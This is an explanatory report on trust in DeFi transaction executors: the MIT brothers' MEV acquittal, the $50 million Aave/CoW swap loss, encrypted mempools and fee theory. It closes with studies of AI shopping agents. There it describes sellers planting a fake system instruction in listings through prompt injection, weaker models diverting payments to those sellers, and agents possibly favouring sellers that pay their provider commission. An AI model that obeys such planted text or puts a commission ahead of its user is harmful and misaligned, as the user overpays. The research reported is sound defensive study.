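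In their version, the bots still bought first, but the brothers sold the obscure tokens instead of buying them. The sales withdrew the money the bots had just paid into the pools and left the bots with tokens they could not resell. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an example from the trial in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

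Ethereum detected that the validator had signed two conflicting headers and slashed it. But a validator's standard deposit was 32 ETH, or $64,000 at $2,000 per ETH, so losing all of it would have cost the brothers less than 0.3 percent of what they took. The penalty could not have deterred them, even though detection was certain.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and three conspiracy offences. A jury deadlocked in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them, and the court closed the case without a retrial.

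### Why the judge acquitted them

Wire fraud requires a *material misrepresentation*, a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it. Prosecutors cited the bait transactions and the false header as misrepresentations.

The defence argued that submitting a transaction is not a promise about where it will end up in a block. Clarke agreed that the brothers' transactions contained no misrepresentations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

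The header contained false information, but Chowdhary quotes Clarke's finding that it "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay's software never read the two fields, so their contents could not have influenced it. The result therefore depended on how the relay was written, and prosecutors would have had a stronger case if the software had relied on the false values.

Prosecutors also argued that the specifications of MEV-Boost, the software that connects validators to relays, described it as designed to stop validators from changing blocks. Flashbots had fixed the flaw within 24 hours. Clarke accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the "spirit" of that design but found that this was not fraud. According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), she described Ethereum as an adversarial environment without terms of use or the safeguards of a regulated market.

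The cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center (2025) had urged this result. It argued that prosecutors wanted to turn "honest" validation into a legal duty that the industry did not recognise, and that not every harm is a legal injury.

At a hearing in 2026, Clarke asked whether the slashing penalty operated like a rule. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer replied that it was only a "disincentive", DL News reports. On that view, a validator may break its commitment if it accepts the penalty. This argument is weaker under CoW's written rules, which prohibit certain conduct as well as setting out what a solver must repay.

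### What the acquittal means for users

The brothers had no agreement with the bots' owners, who were also trying to profit at someone else's expense, so the case did not test what an executor owes a user who entrusts it with an order. Clarke also said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke other laws.

A solver on CoW has joined a service with written rules, and the terms of an order-flow auction may guarantee users a fixed share of each bid, so these executors cannot simply argue that they had no terms to follow. A solver that quotes a price it doesn't intend to honour also makes a statement that the user relies on when signing. But a solver that could deliver 100 units, bids 98.2 and delivers exactly 98.2 may not have lied. A user would probably need to show that the solver had a duty to offer more, and the ruling leaves open whether such a duty exists.

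Prosecutors could also use other laws. Clarke compared the brothers' case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 borrowed millions of dollars from the DeFi service Mango Markets against nearly worthless collateral. In 2025, another judge overturned his fraud conviction because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge also overturned his convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. Prosecutors have appealed.

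goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* explains that US commodities law also covers manipulative schemes that involve no false statement. A future MEV case might therefore succeed without proof of a false statement, if the trades fall under commodities law and prosecutors bring the case in the right place.

### A civil suit over transaction order on Solana

Private lawsuits have not yet established clearer duties. In January 2025, users of Pump.fun, a website for creating and trading new tokens on Solana, sued its parent company and three founders. They later added Jito Labs, Solana Labs and the Solana Foundation as defendants. They claimed that the defendants had let insiders and bots manipulate the order of transactions at ordinary users' expense, and sued under racketeering, consumer protection and other laws.

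The defendants replied that the complaint gave no specific example of the supposedly rigged system. Pump.fun also argued that words such as "fair" and "safe" were too vague to support a claim, as DL News reported.

The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Jito Labs in October 2025, before the judge ruled on the company's request to dismiss them, according to *Crypto Developer Jito Labs Wins Dismissal of Class Action* (2025) by Skadden, the law firm that represented Jito Labs. On August 31, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed all claims against Solana Labs, the Solana Foundation and five executives, according to Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026).

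These defendants built or supported the network and its software. A suit against a solver that had underpaid a user would raise different questions, and the user could point to a specific order and loss. But few users could afford to sue over a loss of $20 or $30.

### Coming back under another name

An excluded executor loses no more than it would cost to re-enter under another name. In the last row of the table, exclusion costs the executor $20,000 in future profit. If it could re-enter for $2,000, all three thresholds in that row would fall by 90 percent.

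A new blockchain address costs almost nothing, so excluding a solver works only if someone checks who controls each new address. CoW vets new solvers and 1inch requires identity checks, but an excluded firm could still return through a new company with different owners on paper. The new company could also use the old one's software, since solver code can be sold, as when Barter bought a rival's in 2025. On Solana, some validators that a stake pool had removed reportedly returned under new identities. There is no good evidence of how often excluded solvers do the same.

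A bond works even against an anonymous executor, as long as the money is the executor's own and stays locked long enough for someone to discover the misconduct. Courts can impose much harsher penalties, but they need a named defendant and a law that covers the conduct. In the Peraire-Bueno case, more than three and a half years passed between the trades and the acquittal.

A bond large enough to deter every theft would be expensive. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain, so a $500,000 bond can deter only thefts of less than $50,000, which is half a percent of a $10 million order. Larger bonds would deter larger thefts but also keep out smaller solvers, which is why CoW DAO put up its own money.

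## How did a 50-million-dollar order return 36,000 dollars of tokens?

On March 12, 2026, a user of Aave, the largest DeFi lending service, paid $50.4 million in dollar-pegged tokens for about $36,000 worth of AAVE, the service's own token. CoW Protocol executed the order. The user lost 99.9 percent of the money, even though the settlement met every condition the user had signed. There is no sign that the solver stole anything.

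The user had deposited USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, and wanted to exchange it for a deposit of AAVE. Aave's website offered this as one operation that withdrew the USDT, traded it through CoW and deposited the AAVE. At the market price of about $111, the user's money was worth about 454,000 AAVE, roughly 3 percent of the total supply. The order was *fill-or-kill*, so a solver had to trade the whole amount at once or not at all.

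### From quote to signature

The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares the reports that Aave and CoW each published two days later. Three solvers supplied quotes, and even the best would have returned AAVE worth only $5 million to $6 million, a loss of about 90 percent. CoW checks quotes by simulating them, and a limit left over from old code made its software reject any route that needed more than 12 million units of gas. The only quote that passed offered about 329 AAVE.

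That quote set the user's limit price. With the automatic slippage tolerance of 1.21 percent, the minimum was

329 × (1 − 0.0121) ≈ 325 AAVE

The rejected route would have failed because it needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster*. But the route's quote would have produced a much safer limit. AAVE worth $5 million is about 45,000 tokens, so the user would have signed an order for at least 44,500 tokens. A solver offering 327 could not have filled it. Unless another solver found a far better route, the order would have expired and the user would have kept the $50.4 million.

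### Two wins without a trade

After the user signed, a solver that CoW calls Solver E found a much better route and won two auctions. It submitted no transaction after either win, then stopped bidding. Solver B won the third auction, although its bids had become worse each time.

CoW had no mechanism to detect a solver that kept winning without settling. Under the penalty caps described earlier, abandoning an order of this size usually costs a solver no more than $20. CoW was still investigating Solver E's failures when it published its report. Solver E's route may also have exceeded Ethereum's gas limit, which would explain why no failed transactions appeared on the chain.

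### How the trade lost its value

In *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE*, Ehsan1579 (2026) traced Solver B's route. The solver first exchanged the USDT for 17,958 ETH in a large Uniswap pool, at an average of 2,808 USDT per ETH. It then spent all the ETH in a pool on another exchange, SushiSwap. That pool held 331.63 AAVE and 17.65 ETH, worth about $73,000 in total.

The user had already lost about $13 million when the order reached the small pool, although Ehsan1579 describes the first trade as normal. Before the trade, the price of AAVE in the SushiSwap pool was 0.0532 ETH. With AAVE at $111, that puts ETH at about $2,085 and the 17,958 ETH at about $37 million. *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K* (Antoine, 2026) gives the same value.

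The formula xy = k explains the rest. Ignoring fees, the small pool had to pay out

331.63 × 17,958 / (17.65 + 17,958) ≈ 331.3 AAVE

This pool can never pay out more than 331.63 AAVE, no matter how much ETH a buyer adds. A $1 million order would have bought about 320 AAVE, so the other $49 million bought only 11 more.

### Who received the money?

The pool now held almost 18,000 ETH and a third of one AAVE, so it would pay anyone who sold it AAVE far more than the AAVE was worth. In the next transaction, a bot sold it about 129 AAVE, worth some $14,000, and received 17,930 ETH by the same formula. The bot paid 13,088 ETH to Titan, the builder, and its operator kept 4,824 ETH.

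Some reports called this a sandwich attack. Ehsan1579 found that nobody had touched the small pool earlier in the block, so it was a back-run, and the user would have lost the money anyway.

The table combines estimates from Antoine, Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* and DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000*. The estimates add up to slightly more than $50.4 million, partly because the sources convert ETH at different prices.

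| Recipient | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Titan, after paying the validator | $33.6 million |
| Back-running bot | $12.5 million |
| Depositors in the pools | $3.5 million |
| Validator run through Lido | $1.2 million |
| User | $36,000 |
| Solver's fee | $340 |

Another 4.06 AAVE, worth about $450, stayed in CoW's settlement contract. The solver therefore had almost nothing to gain from the bad route.

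Aave's own fee is harder to establish. Its founder, Stani Kulechov, first promised to return about $600,000. In its report, Aave lowered the figure to $110,368, based on a 0.25 percent fee recorded with the order, and called the first number "an early rough estimation".

The lower figure, $110,368, is also doubtful. A fee of 0.25 percent on $50.4 million would be about $126,000. Ehsan1579's trace also shows all of the USDT entering the first pool, and the AAVE that came out of the second was worth only about $37,000, so a fee of $110,368 could not have come out of the trade. Aave may have valued its fee at the price the user paid, about $154,000 per AAVE. The fee would then be 0.72 AAVE, worth about $80 on the market. This is a guess, but it would reconcile Aave's figure with the ledger.

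### The suspected leak

The solver sent its transaction through a private channel, but the block explorer Etherscan marked it "confirmed within 30 seconds". CoW says this label appears only if a transaction was first visible in the public mempool. It concluded that a leak had probably enabled the back-runs.

A bot can also back-run a private order without a public leak, if the channel or the builder shares the order with searchers. Titan's small payment to the validator is another reason to doubt that the order leaked publicly. Titan passed on only 568 of the 16,927 ETH it received, or 3.4 percent. Rival builders with the same order and the same bots' bids should have forced it to pay much more. But the bots may have sent their best bids only to Titan, so the low payment does not rule out a leak.

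A leak could have prevented a refund, though it would not have caused the user's loss. If an order-flow auction had sold the back-run for the same 13,088 ETH and returned 90 percent, the refund would have been about 11,800 ETH, or $24 million. The refund might have gone to the solver first, since the solver submitted the transaction.

CoW promised to publish what it found. CoW DAO's summary of March 2026 mentioned the original report but gave no result of the leak inquiry, and neither did its summaries for April and May.

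### Why every later check passed

The limit price comes from the quote, so it offers no protection when the quote is bad. Ehsan1579 examined the public code and found the same weakness in most of the other checks.

| Check | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quote competition | Whether the gas cost and the output were above zero | 329 AAVE passed |
| Order validation | The order with the quote | 325 AAVE passed |
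| Settlement contract | The delivery with the signed minimum | 327.24 AAVE passed |
| Warning on Aave's website | The quote with the market price | 99.9 percent loss, which the user accepted |

Only the warning used the market price, and it was the only check that the user could override.

Measures of execution quality can fail in the same way. The user received 2.29 AAVE more than the signed minimum, which is a surplus of about $250 under CoW's definition, and only 0.5 percent less than the quote. The trade would have looked ordinary to someone monitoring solvers with these two numbers.

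### Two explanations

yyctrader, in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, quotes Aave's view that the main cause was "the routing of a large trade through a market with poor liquidity". Aave distinguished *price impact*, the change in price that a trade itself causes, from slippage after the quote. The user's tolerance for slippage worked as intended, but the quote already contained a 99.9 percent loss. Aave also stressed that the user had seen and accepted this.

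CoW agreed that the market was too small but described a chain of failures, including the gas ceiling, Solver E's failure to settle and the suspected leak. It admitted that a checkbox was a blunt safeguard for a $50 million order and wrote that being "technically correct" was not enough to aim for.

Aave's explanation accounts for most of the loss if the trade had to happen. Even the best quotes would have cost the user about $45 million, so better execution could have saved only $5 million or $6 million. But either organisation could have refused the trade, and then the user would have lost nothing.

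### What did the user agree to?

According to Aave, its website displayed "High price impact (99.9%)" and required the user to tick a box beside the words "I confirm the swap with a potential 100% value loss". Aave's logs recorded that the user ticked it on a mobile device. The record is good evidence that the user accepted the warning, but not that they understood it. The word "potential" suggests a risk, when the quote made a near-total loss almost certain. A clearer warning would have stated that the user was about to pay $50.4 million for tokens worth $36,000.

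Accounts differ on what else the user saw. Flashbots' *The MEV Letter* summarises a second article by Ehsan, who argues that Aave's website showed an optimistic quote while submitting a materially different order. If both accounts are right, the user saw the optimistic quote alongside a severe warning.

Neither organisation had heard from the user when it published its report. Antoine describes a theory that the trade was a deliberate way to move money of unclear origin, but the evidence is circumstantial and nobody has made a formal accusation.

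Other software would have refused the trade. Marc Zeller, who led a group that worked on Aave's governance, said that Aave's previous website had a hard limit of about 30 percent. Aave Labs, the company that runs the website, replaced that system in December 2025. Zeller was in a dispute with Aave Labs over who should receive the new system's fees, so he was not a neutral witness. But the founder of DefiLlama, a data provider, posted a screenshot of its free trading tool blocking the same swap.

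A website that charges 0.25 percent of each completed trade earns nothing from a trade it blocks, but Rekt found no evidence that Aave Labs removed the old limit on purpose.

### Would a 25 percent block have helped?

Aave responded with Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25 percent unless the user has turned the protection off in the settings. Left on, it would have stopped the March trade. The option to turn it off addresses CoW's objection that a user may have good reason to accept a terrible price, for example when a token is collapsing.

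A percentage is a crude limit for very large orders. The block allows a loss of up to $250 on a $1,000 trade, but up to $12.5 million on a $50 million trade. A second limit in dollars would prevent such large losses. Any such block also needs a market price from an independent source, because checking a bad quote against itself would show no loss.

TLDR (2026) reports that Aave and CoW were also considering mandatory waiting periods and prompts to split large orders. A waiting period would give the user time to reconsider or ask someone else. Splitting helps only if the parts go to different pools or enough time passes between them for arbitrage to restore the price. Two consecutive trades in the same fee-free pool together return exactly as much as one trade of the same total size.

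CoW removed the old gas ceiling. In April 2026, CoW DAO also announced that solvers could no longer see one another's bids during an auction. Hiding the bids makes it harder for a weak solver to lower its bid when a stronger one drops out, though there is no evidence that Solver B did so.

A trade in July 2026 had a similar result. The trader paid about $2 million in ETH for tokens worth about $14,500, or 0.7 percent of the amount paid, compared with 0.07 percent in March. A rule blocking trades that lose more than 25 percent relative to market prices would have refused any result below $1.5 million.

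### When solvers run out of money

An order can also fail because solvers are short of funds. On services that move tokens between blockchains, a solver pays the user from its own money on the destination chain and waits for the service to repay it. Augusto and colleagues found that the typical wait was about 21 minutes on Mayan Swift and 16 on deBridge. On Across, it is about two hours.

This wait limits how much business a solver can accept. A solver with $500,000 can pay out at most $1.5 million an hour if repayment takes 20 minutes, but only $250,000 an hour if it takes two hours. Solvers on Across make up for its slow repayment by holding much more money.

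Solvers' balances repeatedly fell sharply between June and November 2025. Most of the value moved within the same four hours of the day, when many users needed the same funds. Augusto and colleagues found no sign that solvers automatically refilled low balances. On deBridge, one solver filled 94 percent of orders, so users had few alternatives if it ran short.

When a solver has no money left to pay out, the user's order waits or fails, but no executor has taken anything. Higher penalties would not help in this case. Larger reserves would, but solvers would have to leave more money idle and would probably charge users for it.

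## Can secrecy or automatic checks replace trust in the executor?

Penalties work only after somebody has noticed the harm. Technical remedies try to prevent it by hiding an order's contents from the executor or by removing the executor's choice of the order's position or price, but each still requires the user to trust somebody.

| Remedy | What the executor loses | Whom the user still trusts | Main cost |
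|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted mempool | Knowledge of the order until its position is final | The wallet and whoever holds the keys | Higher fees, some delay, no back-run refund |
| Secure hardware | Knowledge of the order and control over the program that handles it | The chip's maker and the program's authors | A longer wait if few builders use it |
| One price per batch | Any gain from an order's position within the batch | Whoever closes the batch and picks the price | Waiting for the batch to close |
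| Reference-price check | Freedom to settle far from the market price | The source of the price | More failed trades |

### Encrypted mempools

Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach, in *On the limits of encrypted mempools*, describe the usual steps:

1. The wallet encrypts the transaction and broadcasts it.
2. The network commits to including it in a particular order, without reading it.
3. Once that commitment is final, someone releases the key.
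4. Validators decrypt the transaction and execute it.

The third step causes most of the difficulty. If users kept their own keys, an attacker could submit many encrypted trades around likely victims and reveal only the ones that ended up in profitable positions. Most designs therefore give the key to someone else, often a committee. If any 67 of 100 members can decrypt an order together, 67 can also read it early, and 34 can block it by refusing to take part. Early reading leaves no public evidence, so the chance of detection is close to zero and no bond is large enough to deter it. Unusually frequent sandwich attacks might suggest a leak, but would not identify the members responsible.

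*Delay encryption* does not need a committee. The decryption key is the answer to a puzzle that takes a minimum time to solve, however many processors work on it. But the timing is hard to control, and every transaction eventually becomes readable, including those that never got into a block.

Even when an order is encrypted, the sender's address, the fee settings, and the size and timing of the message often stay visible. The wallet has also usually read the order before encrypting it. The bot on Base that predicted regular purchases could have done so even if the orders had been encrypted.

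Aptos, a blockchain separate from Ethereum, switched on an optional encrypted mempool on October 12, 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Aptos activates Encrypted Mempool on mainnet*. Its validators jointly decrypt transactions using a system that Fernando, Policharla and colleagues (2025) describe in *TrX*. The system added about 20 milliseconds per block in the developers' test with 50 computers.

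The extra fees are more noticeable. Aptos' *Encrypted Pending Transactions* gives a minimum gas price of twice the normal price, plus a fixed charge of 375 gas units. A transfer that uses 150 units costs 0.00105 APT with encryption instead of 0.00015, or seven times as much. By the same formula, a transaction that uses 3,000 units costs only 2.25 times as much.

### Ethereum's proposals

Ethereum's own protocol had no encrypted mempool in late 2026. *EIP-8105* (Luhn, 2025) proposed one in which builders place encrypted orders at the end of a block. Registered *key providers* then publish or withhold the keys, and a committee of validators records which keys arrived in time. The decrypted orders run in the same sequence at the start of the next block, about twelve seconds later.

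The right to withhold a key creates a free option, much like a solver's option to abandon an order. In a forum discussion of the *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool EIP*, one participant explained that a key provider could encrypt its own order to buy ETH and decide at the last moment whether to reveal it. If it had ordered 100 ETH at 2,000 USDC each and the price rose to 2,004, it would reveal the order and gain 400 USDC. If the price fell, it would withhold the key and lose only the fee. Luhn notes that users must also trust the key providers for earlier encrypted orders in the block, because revealing or withholding those orders can change the price later users get.

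LUCID, a rival proposal set out in *EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026), lets users release their own decryption keys. Builders commit to encrypted orders in their bids, before anyone can read them. The sender pays whether or not the key appears, which makes speculative orders more expensive but doesn't remove the option to withhold the key. The sender can also limit how many encrypted orders run first. Encrypted orders can use at most an eighth of a block's capacity in total.

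According to *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the EIP-8105 team later stopped seeking a leading place for its own design in Hegotá, an upgrade planned for 2027, and backed LUCID instead. In *h is for hardness*, a group of core developers opposed giving LUCID that place. They objected that it was too new and exposed details such as gas limits, and that few encrypted mempools were running at scale on any blockchain. They wanted another 6 to 12 months of discussion and prototyping.

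Neither design is among the candidates in *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) or the 62 proposals ranked in *EF Protocol* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). The ethereum.org page *Hegotá* lists only two changes as scheduled and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date of the upgrade. EIP-8105 also depends on a change in the preceding upgrade, Glamsterdam. Developers planned to put Glamsterdam on a test network in October 2026, according to *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026).

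Luhn reports that an encrypted mempool already runs on Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain. Brainbot, a company involved in that work, announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring one to Ethereum's existing block-building market. In *Encrypted frame transactions*, Thiery proposes that builders fix the whole sequence first, then reveal and execute the orders in the same slot. This would avoid the wait for the next block. Even *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* accepts that the realistic choice for now is some version of LUCID or nothing.

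### Encrypted orders earn no refund

Encryption prevents searchers from reading an order, so they cannot bid to back-run it. *SoK* calls this a critical limitation of all current proposals, because it removes the auctions that return money to users. Its author works for Flashbots, which runs such an auction, but the earlier 100,000 USDC swap supports the argument. The user received 47.62 ETH if nobody interfered, 46.67 after a sandwich, and 49.42 after an honest auction with a refund. Encryption would secure the 47.62 ETH, but on average the auction would be better for this user unless the chance of a sandwich exceeded about 65 percent.

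For tokens that trade in only one pool, however, encryption is the better choice even if leaks are rare, because buyers of these tokens rarely have a refund to lose.

Garimidi and colleagues also expect builders to offer users money for their keys. Most users would not know what their orders were worth and might accept too little.

An encrypted mempool protects users even less from solvers, who have to read an order to price it. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, recommends that services for ordinary users hide an intent until solvers have submitted sealed bids. Solvers would then have to bid a rule, such as "3 basis points below the market price", instead of an amount, and someone would have to define the market price.

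### Secure hardware

The usual form of this hardware is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor. The processor signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the program it is running. The wallet checks this statement and encrypts the order so that only the protected program can decrypt it. The program decrypts the orders it receives, discards any that would fail, and arranges the rest by a published rule, such as by fee or time of arrival. The operator can read the orders only once the block is finished, when it is too late to exploit them.

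BuilderNet already uses this method to build blocks on Ethereum, and Flashbots' "fast" mode uses it to run searchers' programs. Unlike an encrypted mempool, the method lets searchers' programs bid for back-runs, so the user can still get a refund.

The user has to trust the chip to withstand attacks by the operator who physically controls it. If the chip fails, the operator could read orders without leaving evidence on the blockchain. An attestation also shows only which program is running, not whether its rules are fair, so a program that favoured its owner's trades could still produce a valid attestation.

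Protection also depends on how many builders use the hardware. If those builders win a third of all blocks, an order sent only to them waits three blocks on average, or about 36 seconds instead of 12.

Intent services could use the same hardware to choose winners. CoW's servers and Uniswap Labs currently choose them out of users' sight. An attested program could prove that it had picked the best bid it received, but not that the solver had offered the best price it could.

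### Why fees alone cannot align users and block producers

If the right fee rule gave producers no reason to depart from it, none of this machinery would be necessary. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World*, prove that no such rule can also make bidding simple for users, unless it charges them nothing. They treat the builder and validator as a single *block producer* and define two conditions:

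- *Incentive compatibility for users*: every user has a bid that is best for them, whatever other users bid and whatever the producer can earn from the block.
- *Incentive compatibility for block producers*: the block that the rules recommend is also the most profitable one for the producer, and the producer cannot gain by adding fake bids.

The producer's profit in the second condition is

MEV from the block + fees received − fees destroyed

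An earlier version, *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2023), uses Ethereum's current fee rule, which destroys a base fee for each transaction, to illustrate the conflict. Suppose the base fee is $5 and the block has room for everyone willing to pay it. Without MEV, a user who values inclusion at $8 should bid $5. But a producer that can earn $4 by back-running the user would accept a bid of $2, because $4 + $2 − $5 leaves a profit of $1. The user's best bid now depends on the producer's MEV, which the user doesn't know. If the rules required the producer to reject the $2 bid, the producer would give up $1 of profit by obeying them.

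The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose a rule meets both conditions, and some user bids their true value and pays $5. Now suppose a different producer earns so much MEV from every transaction in that block that it would include them all whatever they paid. With the original bids, this producer would choose the same block, and the user would still pay $5, since the fee depends only on the block and the bids. If the user bid zero, the producer would still include the transaction, and the user would pay nothing, because a fee cannot exceed the bid. The user therefore saves $5 by bidding zero, which violates the first condition.

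Eliminating fees doesn't solve the problem either. A block producer that receives no fees would choose a block with $1 of MEV over one with none, even if the second were worth $1 million to users.

The theorem doesn't measure how much users lose. For Ethereum's rule, the 2023 version shows that the incentive to underbid grows with the MEV in a user's transaction, so the incentive is small for an ordinary transfer with no MEV.

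Designers have to relax at least one assumption. They can let users guess what to bid, which is roughly what happens today. They can use encryption or hardware to restrict what producers know and do. Or they can add an auction in which searchers' bids reveal how much MEV a transaction contains.

Bahrani and colleagues design an auction of this last kind that gives users, searchers and the producer the right incentives. When transactions are small relative to the block, it guarantees about half of the greatest possible total value, and they prove that no comparable deterministic design can guarantee more. But the auction assumes that the producer earns money only from fees and searchers' bids, which would not be true of a builder that also trades for itself. Garimidi, Heimbach and Roughgarden (2025), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for Leaderless Blockchain Protocols*, have begun to study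 blocks that several producers build together.

### One price for the whole batch

A service can also make the order of trades within a batch irrelevant. It collects orders for a short time, then sets a single price for each pair of tokens so that the amounts bought and sold match. Every trade in that pair executes at that price, so a sandwich attacker would buy and sell at the same price and earn nothing.

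The attacker could still buy in one batch and sell in the next, but would risk a loss if the price fell in between. Searchers might also trade before and after the batch if it fills its orders through public pools.

A common price can still be unfair, as in the earlier example of a solver that secretly owned the buyer's order and set the price at the seller's limit. The user also has to trust whoever closes the batch not to read the orders and add one of their own at the last moment.

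Small batches limit the benefit further. When CoW Protocol's researchers checked, most of its batches contained only one or two orders, and an order alone in its batch has no other order to share a price with.

### A check needs something to check against

A contract can enforce a limit price exactly, because a trade either meets it or doesn't. Xia and colleagues define an intent as a set of such conditions, each either true or false once the transactions have run.

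EIP-7906, a candidate for Hegotá, would let a transaction check its own effects before they become final. For example, a wallet could use it to confirm that no unexpected token had left the user's account. The user or wallet would still have to specify the condition to check.

"The best available price" is not a condition of this kind, because testing it means comparing the result with trades that nobody made, and someone has to choose which of those to include. CoW's official benchmark did not detect the 2025 diversion because it left out a better route.

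A contract could instead use an *oracle*, a service that publishes outside prices on the blockchain. It would cancel a trade if

amount received < amount sold × reference price × (1 − tolerance)

With a 25 percent tolerance, the contract would have required at least 340,500 AAVE for the $50 million Aave order and rejected the solver's 327, whatever the user had ticked on the website.

Such a check is much less useful against small thefts, because the tolerance has to allow for ordinary price movements and slightly outdated prices. With a 1 percent tolerance, a solver could still keep up to $100 of a $10,000 order. The 2025 diversion took about 9 basis points, or $9 on an order of that size, so this check would also have missed it. A tighter tolerance would catch more thefts, but would cancel honest trades whenever the market moved faster than the oracle updated.

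The reference price can also be wrong. Xia and colleagues cite a $1.78 million loss at Moonwell, a DeFi lending service, after someone misconfigured an oracle.

If an automatic check takes its reference price from a single pool, a solver can manipulate that price. Suppose a user sells 100 ETH with a loose limit, and the contract compares the price with a pool that holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. The solver can lower the pool's price from 2,000 to 1,960 USDC by selling it about 10 ETH. It then buys the user's ETH at 1,960, passes the check, and reverses its trade with the pool. This saves the solver 4,000 USDC and costs about 120 in trading fees. Averaging the pool's price over several minutes would make the manipulation harder, but the average would lag behind the market.

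The settlement contracts of CoW, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion enforce the terms of the user's order, but they do not require the trade to match an outside market price. Users therefore depend mainly on competition between solvers to get a better deal than those terms.

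## What is known about AI agents that act against the people they serve?

An *AI agent* is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes steps such as searching, sending messages or paying on someone's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones, and it pays $120 when it could have paid $100. The seller's agent may have bargained better, the seller may have planted misleading text in the listing, or the user's agent may have favoured that seller because its provider earns a commission. The user loses $20 in each case, but the agent exploits the user only if it puts another interest ahead of theirs.

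Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced examples of all three causes. Most used simulated customers or invented products, and the two with real shoppers or traders involved only small sums.

### Weaker agents get worse deals

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long marketplace in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted to bargain. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting them.

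The company ran four copies of the market simultaneously. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Since the people and goods were the same in every copy, the company could compare what each model achieved with the same item.

Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same two people traded the same broken bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku.

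The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal favoured neither side, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

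Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they paid, or on what they earned after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

Nobody lost money because of a weaker agent, since people only carried out the trades from a market in which everyone had Opus. Participants therefore judged Haiku's deals as lists of hypothetical trades. They were also volunteers dealing with colleagues, and 17 of the 69 did not finish the survey. A gap of two or three dollars is also hard to notice in second-hand goods, because they have no standard price.

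An agent can also serve its user badly without facing a stronger opponent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. The customers wanted particular dishes from restaurants or particular services from contractors. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

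Here fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the requested items. If the dishes a customer wants cost $20 on average, the value is $40, and a complete order for $18 scores 22. If the customer also asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the same order scores −18.

When a perfect search tool gave the agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total. With an ordinary search tool, raising the number of results from three to 100 cut the total by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, though the researchers had set GPT-5 to do as little reasoning as possible. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

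The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. This harms the customer whenever a later offer is better, and it rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of charging less.

Bansal and colleagues attribute these losses to agents' mistakes, because nothing in the simulation gave an agent a reason to work against its customer. The study had no human customers, so it could not test whether anyone would have noticed the losses. It used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

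### Sellers can manipulate an agent

The Microsoft team also let some businesses lie in their descriptions by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others tried *prompt injection*, which hides a command in text that the agent is supposed to read only as information. One description contained a fake system instruction to always choose that restaurant first.

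Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or reviews.

Subtler tactics can still mislead stronger models. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested agents on academic, shopping and recruitment choices. The researchers added persuasive wording to options slightly worse than the best one, which could lead even highly capable models to pass over the best option.

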